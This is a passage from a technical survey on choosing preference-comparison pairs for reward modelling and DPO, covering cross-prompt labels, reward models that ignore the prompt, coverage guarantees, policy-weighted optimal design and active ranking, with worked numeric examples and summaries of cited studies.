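The intended policy does not depend on the offsets, so learning them is of no use in itself, and using labels to do so can make the useful estimates worse. In the earlier example with eight responses and 28 labels, suppose each of the four isolated pairs answers a different prompt. Replacing those pairs with a round robin moves 24 of the 28 labels to pairs from different prompts. This raises the effective resistance between two responses to the same prompt from 0.14 to 0.25, so the margins that matter for the policy have 1.75 times the variance.

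This calculation gives every response a separate reward, so comparing across prompts can only help through something the calculation omits, such as features shared by responses to different prompts. Suppose the reward depends on a trait such as the amount of detail, and this trait's variance between prompts is three times its variance among responses to one prompt. The squared difference in detail is then on average four times as large for a random cross-prompt pair as for a same-prompt pair. If the outcomes are equally uncertain, one cross-prompt label gives about as much information about the weight on detail as four same-prompt labels. Cross-prompt pairs may also differ in feature directions that same-prompt differences do not span.

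Another candidate is larger differences in reward, which make labels more reliable. In the longer version of their paper, Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels match the true order at least as often as same-prompt labels. They assume that the rewards of responses to each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. For example, if these distributions are normal with a variance of 1, annotators who follow Bradley–Terry get 72.5% of same-prompt labels right. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, they get 77.8% of cross-prompt labels right. (Sun and colleagues give 67.5% for the first case, but that figure fits a variance of 1 for the reward difference, which here has a variance of 2.)

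Labels that are more often correct are not always more informative. For learning the weight on a single feature, a label is most informative when the two rewards differ by about 2.4, so that the better response wins 92% of the time. Such a label carries about seven times as much information as one on a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5. The information falls as the difference grows beyond 2.4. Sun and colleagues' own error bound also favours comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

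Cross-prompt labels might also act as regularisation, because they constrain the reward offsets between prompts, which same-prompt labels leave undetermined. This could help training avoid some poor solutions, but the experiments below do not isolate the effect.

### Experiments with a simulated annotator

In their conference paper, Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of label using responses from six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with just over 40,000 training prompts in each. Instead of human annotators, they used a strong existing reward model to score both responses. Each label was then drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probability for the difference in scores, so roughly 30% of the labels were wrong.

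For each setting, they trained new reward models on 40,000 labels. Some were small neural networks fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, and others were classifiers that predicted whether a response had won its comparison. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and scored that response with the original reward model. All 500 responses answer the same prompt, so knowing the offset could not improve the choice.

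Cross-prompt labels gave better results than same-prompt labels across the datasets, language models and types of reward model. To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. One contained the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt, which were similar in quality, and the other contained the best and worst. With similar responses, reward models trained on same-prompt labels often didn't help in choosing responses, while those trained on cross-prompt labels helped substantially. With the best and worst responses, cross-prompt labels had little advantage but did no evident harm.

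Across these datasets and the ordinary random pairs, cross-prompt labels helped most where the same-prompt pairs had the smallest average score difference, and the correlation was strong. Random pairs had differences about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so same-prompt pairs in ordinary data may often be too close in score.

The test with middle-ranked responses is also evidence for shared features. The design implies that its cross-prompt pairs came from those same middle-ranked responses. If so, most of the reward differences in these pairs were differences between prompts. The resulting models could still pick good responses within a prompt, so some of what distinguishes a well-answered prompt from a badly answered one must also distinguish good from bad answers to a single prompt. The test with the best and worst responses suggests that a developer who can generate more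 varied responses to each prompt may not need cross-prompt labels.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) repeated the comparison with three of the language models and eight rules for choosing which pairs to label. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each. This gives 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs, and about 25 million cross-prompt pairs if each of those is counted in both orders. For each kind of comparison, they applied the rules to a random sample of 20,000 pairs. They measured how well the reward models ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good the top-ranked response was.

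Cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient in most cases, and the improvement appeared with all eight rules. It was largest for a rule that picks the pairs with predicted win probabilities closest to one half. Shared features explain this better than larger reward differences, which are an unlikely cause because the rule picks pairs with predicted differences close to zero. Two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal predicted rewards are often near-duplicates, so labeling them provides little information, whereas responses to different prompts can have equal predicted rewards and still differ in many features.

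### Would people give the same labels?

In both studies, a single reward model scored every response, so all prompts shared one scale. That scale may have little to do with human judgement. If the reward model was trained on same-prompt preferences, its offsets between prompts, and therefore its cross-prompt labels, partly reflect how it happened to generalise. Another network may learn these offsets easily, but people's judgements across prompts may be less regular.

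Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people have a single reward scale in mind. They consider this plausible for closely related prompts, since changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning should hardly affect which responses are helpful. But if the reward changes sharply from prompt to prompt, what a model learns from one prompt may not apply to another.

A further danger is that a hard prompt gets mistaken for a bad answer. In this example, reward rises by 0.5 for each unit of length, but responses to the hard prompt score 3 less than responses of the same length to the easy prompt would:

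| Prompt | Length of response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Easy | 2 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 3 | −1.5 |
| Hard | 4 | −1.0 |

If length is the reward model's only feature, fitting the two same-prompt margins gives length the correct weight of 0.5. A least-squares fit to the four cross-prompt margins gives −0.83, and a policy trained on that reward would favour short answers. The error disappears if the reward model can represent difficulty separately, as a network that reads the prompt might. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids the error even if nobody has identified difficulty as a cause.

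Bansal and colleagues collected human labels on 2,000 comparisons, both same-prompt and cross-prompt, for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. Annotators could also call a comparison equal. The table shows how often the human annotators agreed with each other:

| Task | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Dialogue | 70.1% | 68.8% |

People can therefore make these judgements, with somewhat less agreement. Surprisingly, agreement fell more for summaries, where the task never changes, than for open-ended dialogue. This may be because comparing summaries of different posts means checking each against its own source.

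Bansal and colleagues also examined how preferences between responses to different prompts related to same-prompt preferences. When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still chose a winner 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier winner only about half the time. They preferred the earlier loser in 19% of cases and called 28% equal. Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that preferences depend on context. But a single reward scale could produce the same pattern, because the loser of a good pair may well be better than the winner of a bad pair.

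They used the human labels only for this analysis. For training, they collected about 50,000 labels from ChatGPT, so the experiment does not show how well a model would learn from people's cross-prompt judgements. Their method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), adapts DPO to cross-prompt pairs. ChatGPT also judged the trained models' summaries against reference summaries. A Mistral-7B model trained with JPO on an equal mix of same-prompt and cross-prompt labels won 71.9% of the time, 4.2 percentage points more than one trained with DPO on the same number of labels, all from same-prompt pairs. Training with JPO on cross-prompt labels alone gave 71.7%.

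DPO needs adapting because the term it normally drops, $\beta\log Z(x)$, differs between prompts:

$$r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x_1)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x_2)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x_2)} + \beta\log\frac{Z(x_1)}{Z(x_2)}.$$

JPO replaces the last term with one based on the model's probability for each prompt, so training can adjust that probability to account for differences between prompts. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts chosen and rejected responses from related prompts, using existing labels. Its loss, which *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) writes out, scores each response under its own prompt but has no term to account for differences between prompts, so those differences can change the policy.

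The method also assumes that a response chosen for one prompt is better than a response rejected for another. Bansal and colleagues' annotators confirmed this only about half the time. *Relative Preference Optimization* weights the pairs by how similar their prompts are, which should make the assumption more likely to hold. Bansal and colleagues also suggest using similarity to decide what to compare. They doubt that annotators could sensibly compare an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, since the first prompt calls for help and the second for a refusal.

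### Reward models that ignore the prompt

A reward model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving too little weight to the prompt. In most preference datasets, each pair of responses appears under only one prompt. The model can fit the labels without using the prompt, by learning which kinds of response tend to win, such as long or neatly formatted ones. Cross-prompt comparisons do not prevent this, because each response still appears only with its own prompt.

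Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested for this problem by replacing the prompts in a reward model's training data with other prompts from the same data. With QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong reward model, the margins between responses stayed centred on their original values. The margins should often have changed, since a response that answers one question well may be useless for another.

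They divide each margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part. To find the prompt-free part $\Delta_2$, they solve

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\Delta_2\big)\Big] = \tfrac12,$$

where the average weights each prompt by its probability given the two responses. Once $\Delta_2$ is subtracted, the remaining margins favour neither response on average. For example, if three equally likely prompts give margins of 3, 2 and −1, the prompt-free part is about 1.5 and the prompt-related parts are 1.5, 0.5 and −2.5.

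The weights are hard to get right. If two long, specific responses are plausible for only one prompt, the equation counts their whole margin as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues also say their additive split may not suit every reward model, so they use it to choose training examples and keep the full reward as the score. At each step, they train on the pairs with small or negative prompt-free margins and put the others back for possible later use.

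They first tried this on a version of SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit answers, in which the longer response won 80% of the comparisons. Average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two responses, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. In another test, they added copies of comparisons with the labels reversed and a new instruction in the prompt. The instruction asked for the shortest possible response if the longer one had originally won, and for the longest possible response otherwise. A model that used the prompt could learn from both versions. With the added pairs, ordinary training reached 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without them, and choosing examples by prompt-free margin reached 51.6%. Adding pairs that make the prompt matter may therefore lower accuracy if the training method lets the model learn a shortcut from them.

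In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues change the training signal instead of the choice of examples. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt's intent from the response, and use the reconstruction error to regularise the reward model.

### Rejected responses borrowed from other prompts

A more direct remedy is to show the reward model responses that do not belong to the prompt. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give each prompt the two responses from its own comparison and four borrowed from two other comparisons. These six responses make 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs combine one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the method labels the borrowed one as worse. The remaining six pairs contain only borrowed responses, and the method labels them as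 ties.

The 14 extra labels need no annotator. Unlike in cross-prompt comparisons, both responses are judged against the same prompt, so the per-prompt offset still cancels. The extra labels are meant to make superficial traits useless for predicting the winner. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the original comparisons, so a model that always picks it is right 80% of the time. When a pair includes a randomly borrowed response, the model is right only about half the time, so its accuracy over the original pair and the eight new pairs with a winner falls to about 53%. The ties add direct evidence that length alone should make no difference.

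With a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to train policies with DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 7.27 to 8.31. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which develops a different method, also reports that the borrowed responses are effective.

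Mao and colleagues compared RRM with their own method, averaging over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 rows give length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Standard training | RRM | Choosing by prompt-free margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B reward model | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B reward model | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| AlpacaEval 2, policy trained with DPO | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
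| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 responses | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

RRM improved on standard training in every row, but its gain with DPO was 9 points here, compared with 19 in the original paper, which used a different model and data. Choosing examples by prompt-free margin did better than RRM on RewardBench, but the two methods performed almost equally after DPO.

The automatic labels are sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues assume that even the rejected response to a prompt is an acceptable answer, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. This is doubtful for harmful requests. If the original response gives dangerous instructions, a polite refusal written for another prompt may be better, yet the method labels it as worse. The ties can also be wrong. An insulting response is worse than a courteous one under almost any prompt, so some preferences that don't depend on the prompt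 are worth keeping.

Most borrowed responses are also easy to reject, because they are about something else. They can teach a model to tell whether a response is on topic, but not which of two relevant answers is more accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach only coarse preferences about refusals or format and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. Borrowed responses therefore work best as a free addition to human labels on pairs of relevant answers.

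## Which pairs help the final policy most?

The reward margin between two responses may hardly matter if the policy rarely gives either one, even when both answer the prompt. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the intended policy gives two responses 45% of the time each. If the estimated margin between them is wrong by 1, the trained policy gives one about two thirds of the time and the other about a quarter. The same error between two responses that the policy gives once in a million times changes almost nothing. A set of pairs that estimates every reward equally well therefore uses many labels on margins that barely affect the policy.

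A very large overestimate is different, because it can make a rare response common.

### Responses that few labels cover

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, studies the greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward. They prove that for at least one problem with four responses and one way of sampling pairs, this policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels the developer collects.

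In a simpler example, response B has a reward of 1, and responses A and C have rewards of 0. Annotators compare A with B thousands of times but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison, and if it does, the fitted reward ranks C above B. The greedy policy then always gives C and loses a reward of 1, so the expected loss is at least 0.27 however many times annotators compare A with B.

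The remedy in the paper is pessimism, which means judging each policy by a cautious estimate of its reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $\hat w$ be the fitted weights and $z_\pi$ the average features of the policy's responses, minus a fixed reference point. The cautious estimate is

$$\hat w^\top z_\pi \;-\; c\,\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\,\Sigma^{-1} z_\pi},$$

where $\Sigma$ averages the products of the feature differences in the compared pairs, with a small constant added to its diagonal if necessary. The second term is large when the policy's responses differ from the reference point in directions that the pairs hardly cover. The reference point is needed because labels reveal only margins, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data. In the example, that would be B. The penalty for each response is then proportional to the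 square root of its effective resistance to B, so it is tiny for A and large for C, and a large enough $c$ keeps the policy on B.

With pessimism, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ labels. It also depends on how well the pairs cover the best policy's responses, but not those of other policies. Researchers call this requirement single-policy coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

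### How much coverage DPO needs

The cautious estimate is hard to compute for a large neural network, so developers rely on the KL penalty instead. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty is too weak. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_0$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a fitted margin of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

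Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. *Square$\chi$PO* (2025) explains that the change adds a linear term, so the implicit reward depends on the ratio itself as well as its logarithm. If the less preferred response keeps its reference probability, the same margin of 1 makes the other response only about 8.8 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage, whereas guarantees for methods without pessimism generally require the data to cover every policy that training could produce.

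*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs this stronger condition, known as global coverage. The argument also uses three responses. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B but never C. DPO's implicit rewards for A and B could both be 0.1 too low. The margin between them would still be right, so the error would not show up in labels on this pair. But at $\beta = 0.1$ both probabilities would be too small by a factor of $e$, and the remaining 63% would go to C. The KL penalty would then be infinite, because the reference policy never gives C. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty would be finite, but the ratio between the two policies' probabilities could still be enormous.

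Training a separate reward model and then generating responses from the current policy needs less coverage than DPO. If the learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues get some of this benefit in DPO by adding a KL penalty computed on the model's own responses, which requires no extra labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its KL divergence from 69 to 49.

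Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the KL penalty. They show that single-policy coverage is enough without pessimism if the developer fits a reward or preference model and then trains the best policy for it under the penalty. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum then takes a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. They disagree with Huang and colleagues mostly about the goal. Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its reward alone, whereas Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty, as the definition of the intended policy does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the intended policy can't change any response's probability by a factor of more than $e^{1/\beta}$, so it can't move all its probability to a response that the reference policy almost never gives. However, that factor is again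 about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, and Wu and colleagues' bound for online learning grows in proportion to it.

All these results favour including responses that the intended policy is likely to give. DPO also needs data on responses that the policy might drift towards, which is harder to plan for.

### Designs chosen before any labels arrive

Coverage says which responses the pairs should involve, but not how many labels each pair should get. Statisticians treat this as a problem of optimal design. If comparisons are close to even, $n$ labels estimate the feature weights with a covariance matrix of about $4\Sigma^{-1}/n$. There are several standard ways of making this matrix small:

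- A D-optimal design minimises its determinant, and so the volume of the joint confidence region for the weights.
- An A-optimal design minimises its trace, and so the average variance of the weights.
- A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction, which here means the margin that is hardest to estimate.

When each response has its own reward, the A and G criteria are equivalent to the average and largest effective resistance. The round robin is the best design for eight evenly matched responses by all three criteria.

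The calculation changes when the responses aren't evenly matched, because lopsided comparisons carry less information. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Graßhoff and Schwabe that the best design under Bradley–Terry can depend strongly on the unknown rewards. For three responses with equal rewards, the D-optimal design gives each pair a third of the labels. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 4, it gives half the labels to each pair of neighbours and never compares the best response with the worst. The developer doesn't know the rewards in advance, but can base the design on a plausible guess or revise it as labels arrive. PILAF does the latter by changing how the model generates responses.

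Recent designs for preference data also differ in the error they try to reduce. Han and colleagues describe two from 2024. Mukherjee and colleagues choose comparisons to learn an accurate ranking of items. Scheid and colleagues choose them to learn a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and measure success by regret, the reward lost by not picking the best response. Neither goal is exactly the same as learning the intended policy. Misordering two responses that the model will never give counts as an error in a ranking design but doesn't affect the policy, and a correct ranking doesn't determine how much better one response is than another.

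### A criterion for the policy itself

Han and colleagues start from the policy's shortfall on the training objective. The developer generates a pool of candidate responses for each prompt. A sampling design $D$ sets the share of labels that each pair of responses to the same prompt receives, and DPO then trains a policy on the resulting labels. They seek the $D$ that gives this policy the highest expected score.

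The first step is to measure how much an error in the policy's parameters matters. The shortfall is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the intended policy, which has parameters $\theta^*$. For a small parameter error $\Delta$, this is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top I(\theta^*)\,\Delta, \qquad I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

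$I$ is the policy's Fisher information matrix. It is large in directions where changing the parameters would noticeably change the probabilities of responses the policy often gives. For example, if all the likely responses to every prompt are equally polite, an error in the weight on politeness hardly matters.

The second step is to measure how precisely the labels determine each direction. Let $g$ be the gradient of a pair's margin under DPO's implicit reward. The design's covariance matrix is

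$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[g\,g^\top\big],$$

and the error in the fitted parameters has a covariance of roughly $\Sigma_D^\dagger/n$, up to constants, where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Putting the two steps together gives an expected shortfall proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^\dagger(\theta^*)\big).$$

The trace adds up the estimation error in every direction, weighted by how much that direction matters to the policy.

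Han and colleagues prove that, once there are enough labels, DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times this quantity. For any training method that uses the same design, the shortfall averaged over a range of possible targets is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. Both bounds shrink as $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for pessimism, because the shortfall near the optimum depends on the square of the parameter error.

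The gap between the two constants can be very large, partly because it depends on the square of the smallest probability that any allowed policy can give a candidate. With eight candidates and scores between −5 and 5 before the softmax, the bound on that probability is about 6 in a million. The theorem therefore can't show that a design with a 5% lower trace is better. The constants also absorb the difference between even and lopsided comparisons, so the criterion gives the same weight to a label comparing an excellent response with a terrible one as to a label comparing two close responses.

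Since $\theta^*$ is unknown, the practical version uses the reference policy's parameters, $\theta_0$, in both matrices. Han and colleagues justify this by noting that the KL penalty keeps the intended policy near the reference policy. They prove that the resulting design's trace is within a constant factor of the best possible trace, where the factor depends on the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$.

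### The criterion for a single prompt

For one prompt and a separate parameter for each response, both matrices become simple. If $\pi_i$ is the policy's probability of response $i$ and $e_i$ is the list with a 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere, then

$$I = \sum_{i<j}\pi_i\pi_j\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_D = \beta^2 L_D,$$

where $L_D$ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each line weighted by its pair's share of the labels. The formula for effective resistance then gives

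$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^\dagger\big) = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\sum_{i<j}\pi_i\pi_j\,R_{ij}.$$

The resistance between two responses is weighted in proportion to the probability that two independent draws from the policy would be those two responses. If comparisons are close to even, the expected shortfall is about $2/(\beta n)$ times the weighted sum.

Suppose the policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table compares four ways of dividing the labels:

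| Design | A–B | A–C | B–C | Average resistance | Policy-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| Star on A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.67 | 0.36 |
| Star on B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| Best for the policy | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19% | 2.10 | 0.325 |

The two stars are equally good for estimating the rewards in general, but the star on B needs about 39% more labels to train an equally good policy. This is because it links A to C only through B, and the A–C margin is one of the two that matter most. The best design for the policy estimates the margins involving A more precisely but is slightly less precise on average. But it improves on equal weights by less than 5%, so with three candidates a developer would gain little from calculating it.

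The advantage can be larger with more candidates. Suppose there are eight, of which two have a probability of 45% each and the other six share the remaining 10% equally. One obvious shortcut is to draw two different responses according to the policy's probabilities and compare those:

| | Equal weights | Drawn by probability | Best for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the pair of likely responses | 4% | 74% | 31% |
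| Labels on the 12 mixed pairs | 43% | 26% | 47% |
| Labels on the 15 pairs of unlikely responses | 54% | under 1% | 22% |
| Policy-weighted sum | 2.08 | 2.45 | 1.22 |

The best design reduces the expected shortfall by 41% compared with equal weights, but the shortcut increases it. Likely responses should get more labels, but not in proportion to their probability, because each additional label on the same pair helps less than the last. When a developer splits labels between separate quantities, each one's best share is proportional to the square root of its importance.

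These calculations use the intended policy's probabilities, and the reference policy may be a poor substitute. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 as before, but the intended policy produces B 80% of the time and A only 10%. The design based on the reference policy then has a sum of 0.37, worse than the 0.34 for equal weights. At $\beta=0.1$, small differences in reward are enough to cause this shift in probabilities, with rewards of 0 for A, 0.21 for C and 0.42 for B.

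The problem is worse when the design also divides labels between prompts. If the reference policy gives the responses to one prompt probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and those to an equally common prompt 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first prompt should get about three times as many labels because the policy is less certain about it. But if the policy is confidently wrong about the second prompt, the design gives few labels to the prompt where the policy most needs to change.

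### Experiments with the trace criterion

Han and colleagues first tested the criterion on artificial data, where they knew the true reward. They compared the best design for the true target, the design based on the reference policy, equal weights, and the shortcut of drawing responses according to their probability under the reference policy. They ran the comparison both with a separate parameter for each response and with a policy based on features of the prompt and response. The first two, both trace designs, had similarly small shortfalls. Equal weights needed more labels to do as well, and the shortcut did badly, as it does in the eight-candidate example.

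In the first of these tests, the two trace designs match closely partly because Han and colleagues gave the responses nearly equal rewards, which keeps the intended policy close to the reference policy unless $\beta$ is very small. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases where training has to change the policy a lot.

They then trained GPT-2-large on film reviews from IMDb, using a sentiment classifier as the reward for evaluation. They tested two decisions separately, each with a budget of 175 labels. In the first test, they had 1,000 prompts with two responses each and chose which 175 prompts to label. The baseline was the first 175 prompts. In the second, they had 175 prompts with eight responses each and chose one pair per prompt. The baseline was the first two responses.

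Calculating the criterion for every parameter of the network would take too much computation, so they used the model's internal representation of the last token of each response. They fitted a linear approximation to the reference policy's log-probabilities, estimated $I$ from it, and searched for the design with the lowest trace. They repeated the first test 30 times and the second 80 times, with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5. In both tests, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy.

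The last experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 existing preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the pairs and compared training on them with training on the first 50% or 60% of the pool. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts against the preferred responses in the dataset. The models trained on the selected pairs had higher win rates at both percentages and at all three sampling temperatures (settings for how random the model's answers are).

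With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a small difference at one temperature could be chance. Agreement across temperatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers at each budget come from the same trained models. The budgets also leave little room to be selective. Two independent random halves of the pool would share about half their pairs, and no pair could appear twice, however informative. The experiment tests how to choose among existing pairs, not how to generate many candidates and decide which to compare.

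The baselines are the main weakness of the experiments on language models. Taking the first pairs is the same as choosing at random if the data are in random order. Otherwise, the first half of the Anthropic pool may have a different mix of helpfulness and harmlessness from the whole, and sampling from all of it might have been enough to help. Han and colleagues didn't compare their method with an A- or D-optimal design, or with a simple rule such as choosing the two responses whose representations differ most. All of these rules tend to give a high weight to pairs with a large feature difference. The gains could therefore come from avoiding pairs of nearly identical responses, which would make the policy's information matrix unnecessary. Comparing the method with an A-optimal design on the same features would test this directly, since that design differs from the trace criterion only in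 leaving the matrix out.

Both models are also small and old, and a stronger reference policy might generate candidates whose differences are too subtle for the last token's representation to capture. Human annotators labelled the Anthropic pairs, but only automatic judges evaluated the trained models.

Finally, the theory assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the network's parameters gives exactly the intended policy. Without it, the choice of pairs can determine which wrong policy DPO approaches, as in the earlier one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues. In that example, the trace criterion happens to make the right choice, putting every label on the responses worth 1 and 2 because their margin changes most with the parameter. The theorem doesn't guarantee this in general, and Han and colleagues list realisability among the assumptions that may hold only approximately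 for large neural policies.

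## Should the next comparison depend on the answers so far?

The best sampling design depends on the rewards, which a developer has to guess if the design is fixed in advance. In active learning, the developer instead collects labels in rounds, fits a reward model after each round, and uses it to choose the next pairs. This can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank a fixed set of items, but results with language models are mixed.

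### Ranking a fixed set of items

Suppose annotators never make mistakes and a developer wants to rank 100 responses. Choosing the pairs in advance would require all 4,950, because any two responses might be neighbours in the ranking, and only a direct comparison can order neighbours. Inserting the responses one at a time into a sorted list, choosing each comparison based on the answers so far, takes at most 573 comparisons, because each answer rules out about half of the places where the new response could go.

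Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that known structure among the items can reduce the number of comparisons much further. They represent each item as a point in space, described by $d$ features, and assume that people prefer items closer to some unknown ideal point. Each answer then shows which side of the boundary midway between two items the ideal point is on. With 100 items and two features, the 4,950 boundaries divide the plane into at most about 12 million regions, each with its own ranking. If every answer halved the number of possible regions, 24 answers would be enough. Their method asks about a pair only if earlier answers leave both outcomes possible, and the number of questions grows on average roughly as $d\log n$ for $n$ items. If the pairs are chosen at random, almost all of them are needed.

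Real labels are noisy. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and When Parametric Assumptions Do Not Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by counting wins to estimate each item's score, which is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The method keeps comparing an item until the confidence interval for its score shows which part of the ranking it belongs to. Separating the top items from the rest takes about $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons for each item, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\Delta$ is the difference between that item's score and the nearest score on the other side of the dividing line.

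Suppose two of 100 items have a $\Delta$ of 0.02 and the other 98 have a $\Delta$ of 0.2. The adaptive method needs about 7,450 comparisons in these units, while comparing every item as often as the hardest one requires would take 250,000. If all the items were equally hard to place, adapting would barely reduce the number of comparisons. Heckel and colleagues also prove that assuming the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number needed by at most a logarithmic factor, if no win probability is close to 0 or 1.

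Counting wins requires comparing the same items many times. This suits the public leaderboards mentioned earlier, where each model appears in thousands of comparisons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how a leaderboard of this kind can choose pairs. If a pair of models has $n$ votes and an estimated variance of $v$ per vote, its chance of selection is proportional to

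$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{v}{n+1}},$$

which is the expected reduction in the uncertainty from one more vote. For the same $v$, a pair with 100 votes is about 32 times as likely to be selected as one with 1,000, so newly added models quickly catch up.

When each response is compared only once, win counts don't accumulate, so earlier labels can help only through features that responses share. In this respect, reward modelling is closer to Jamieson and Nowak's problem. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each label is evidence of which side of a boundary the unknown weights lie on, though noisy labels can be wrong.

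### What makes a pair informative

Shen and colleagues apply this idea to the last layer of a reward model, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features from the layer before. If $z_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance that the first response wins, the labels' Fisher information about the weights is

$$\mathcal I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top.$$

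The inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A pair adds a lot to the matrix if its responses differ widely in their features and the outcome is uncertain. With only one feature, these conditions conflict, because a wide difference makes the outcome predictable. With several features, the effects of the differences on the reward can cancel, leaving the outcome uncertain. The table shows this for two features, accuracy and length, each with an estimated weight of 1. The last column is $p(1-p)$ times the squared norm of $z$.

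| Difference in accuracy | Difference in length | Predicted margin | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.22 |

The first pair is by far the most informative, but any number of labels on pairs like it would reveal only the difference between the two weights. The developer also needs pairs like the last one, which reveal the sum. D-optimality favours a mix of the two because it maximises the determinant of $\mathcal I$, which is 0 for two pairs of the first kind and about 1 for one of the first kind and one of the last.

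Shen and colleagues' benchmark includes these seven rules:

| Rule | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|
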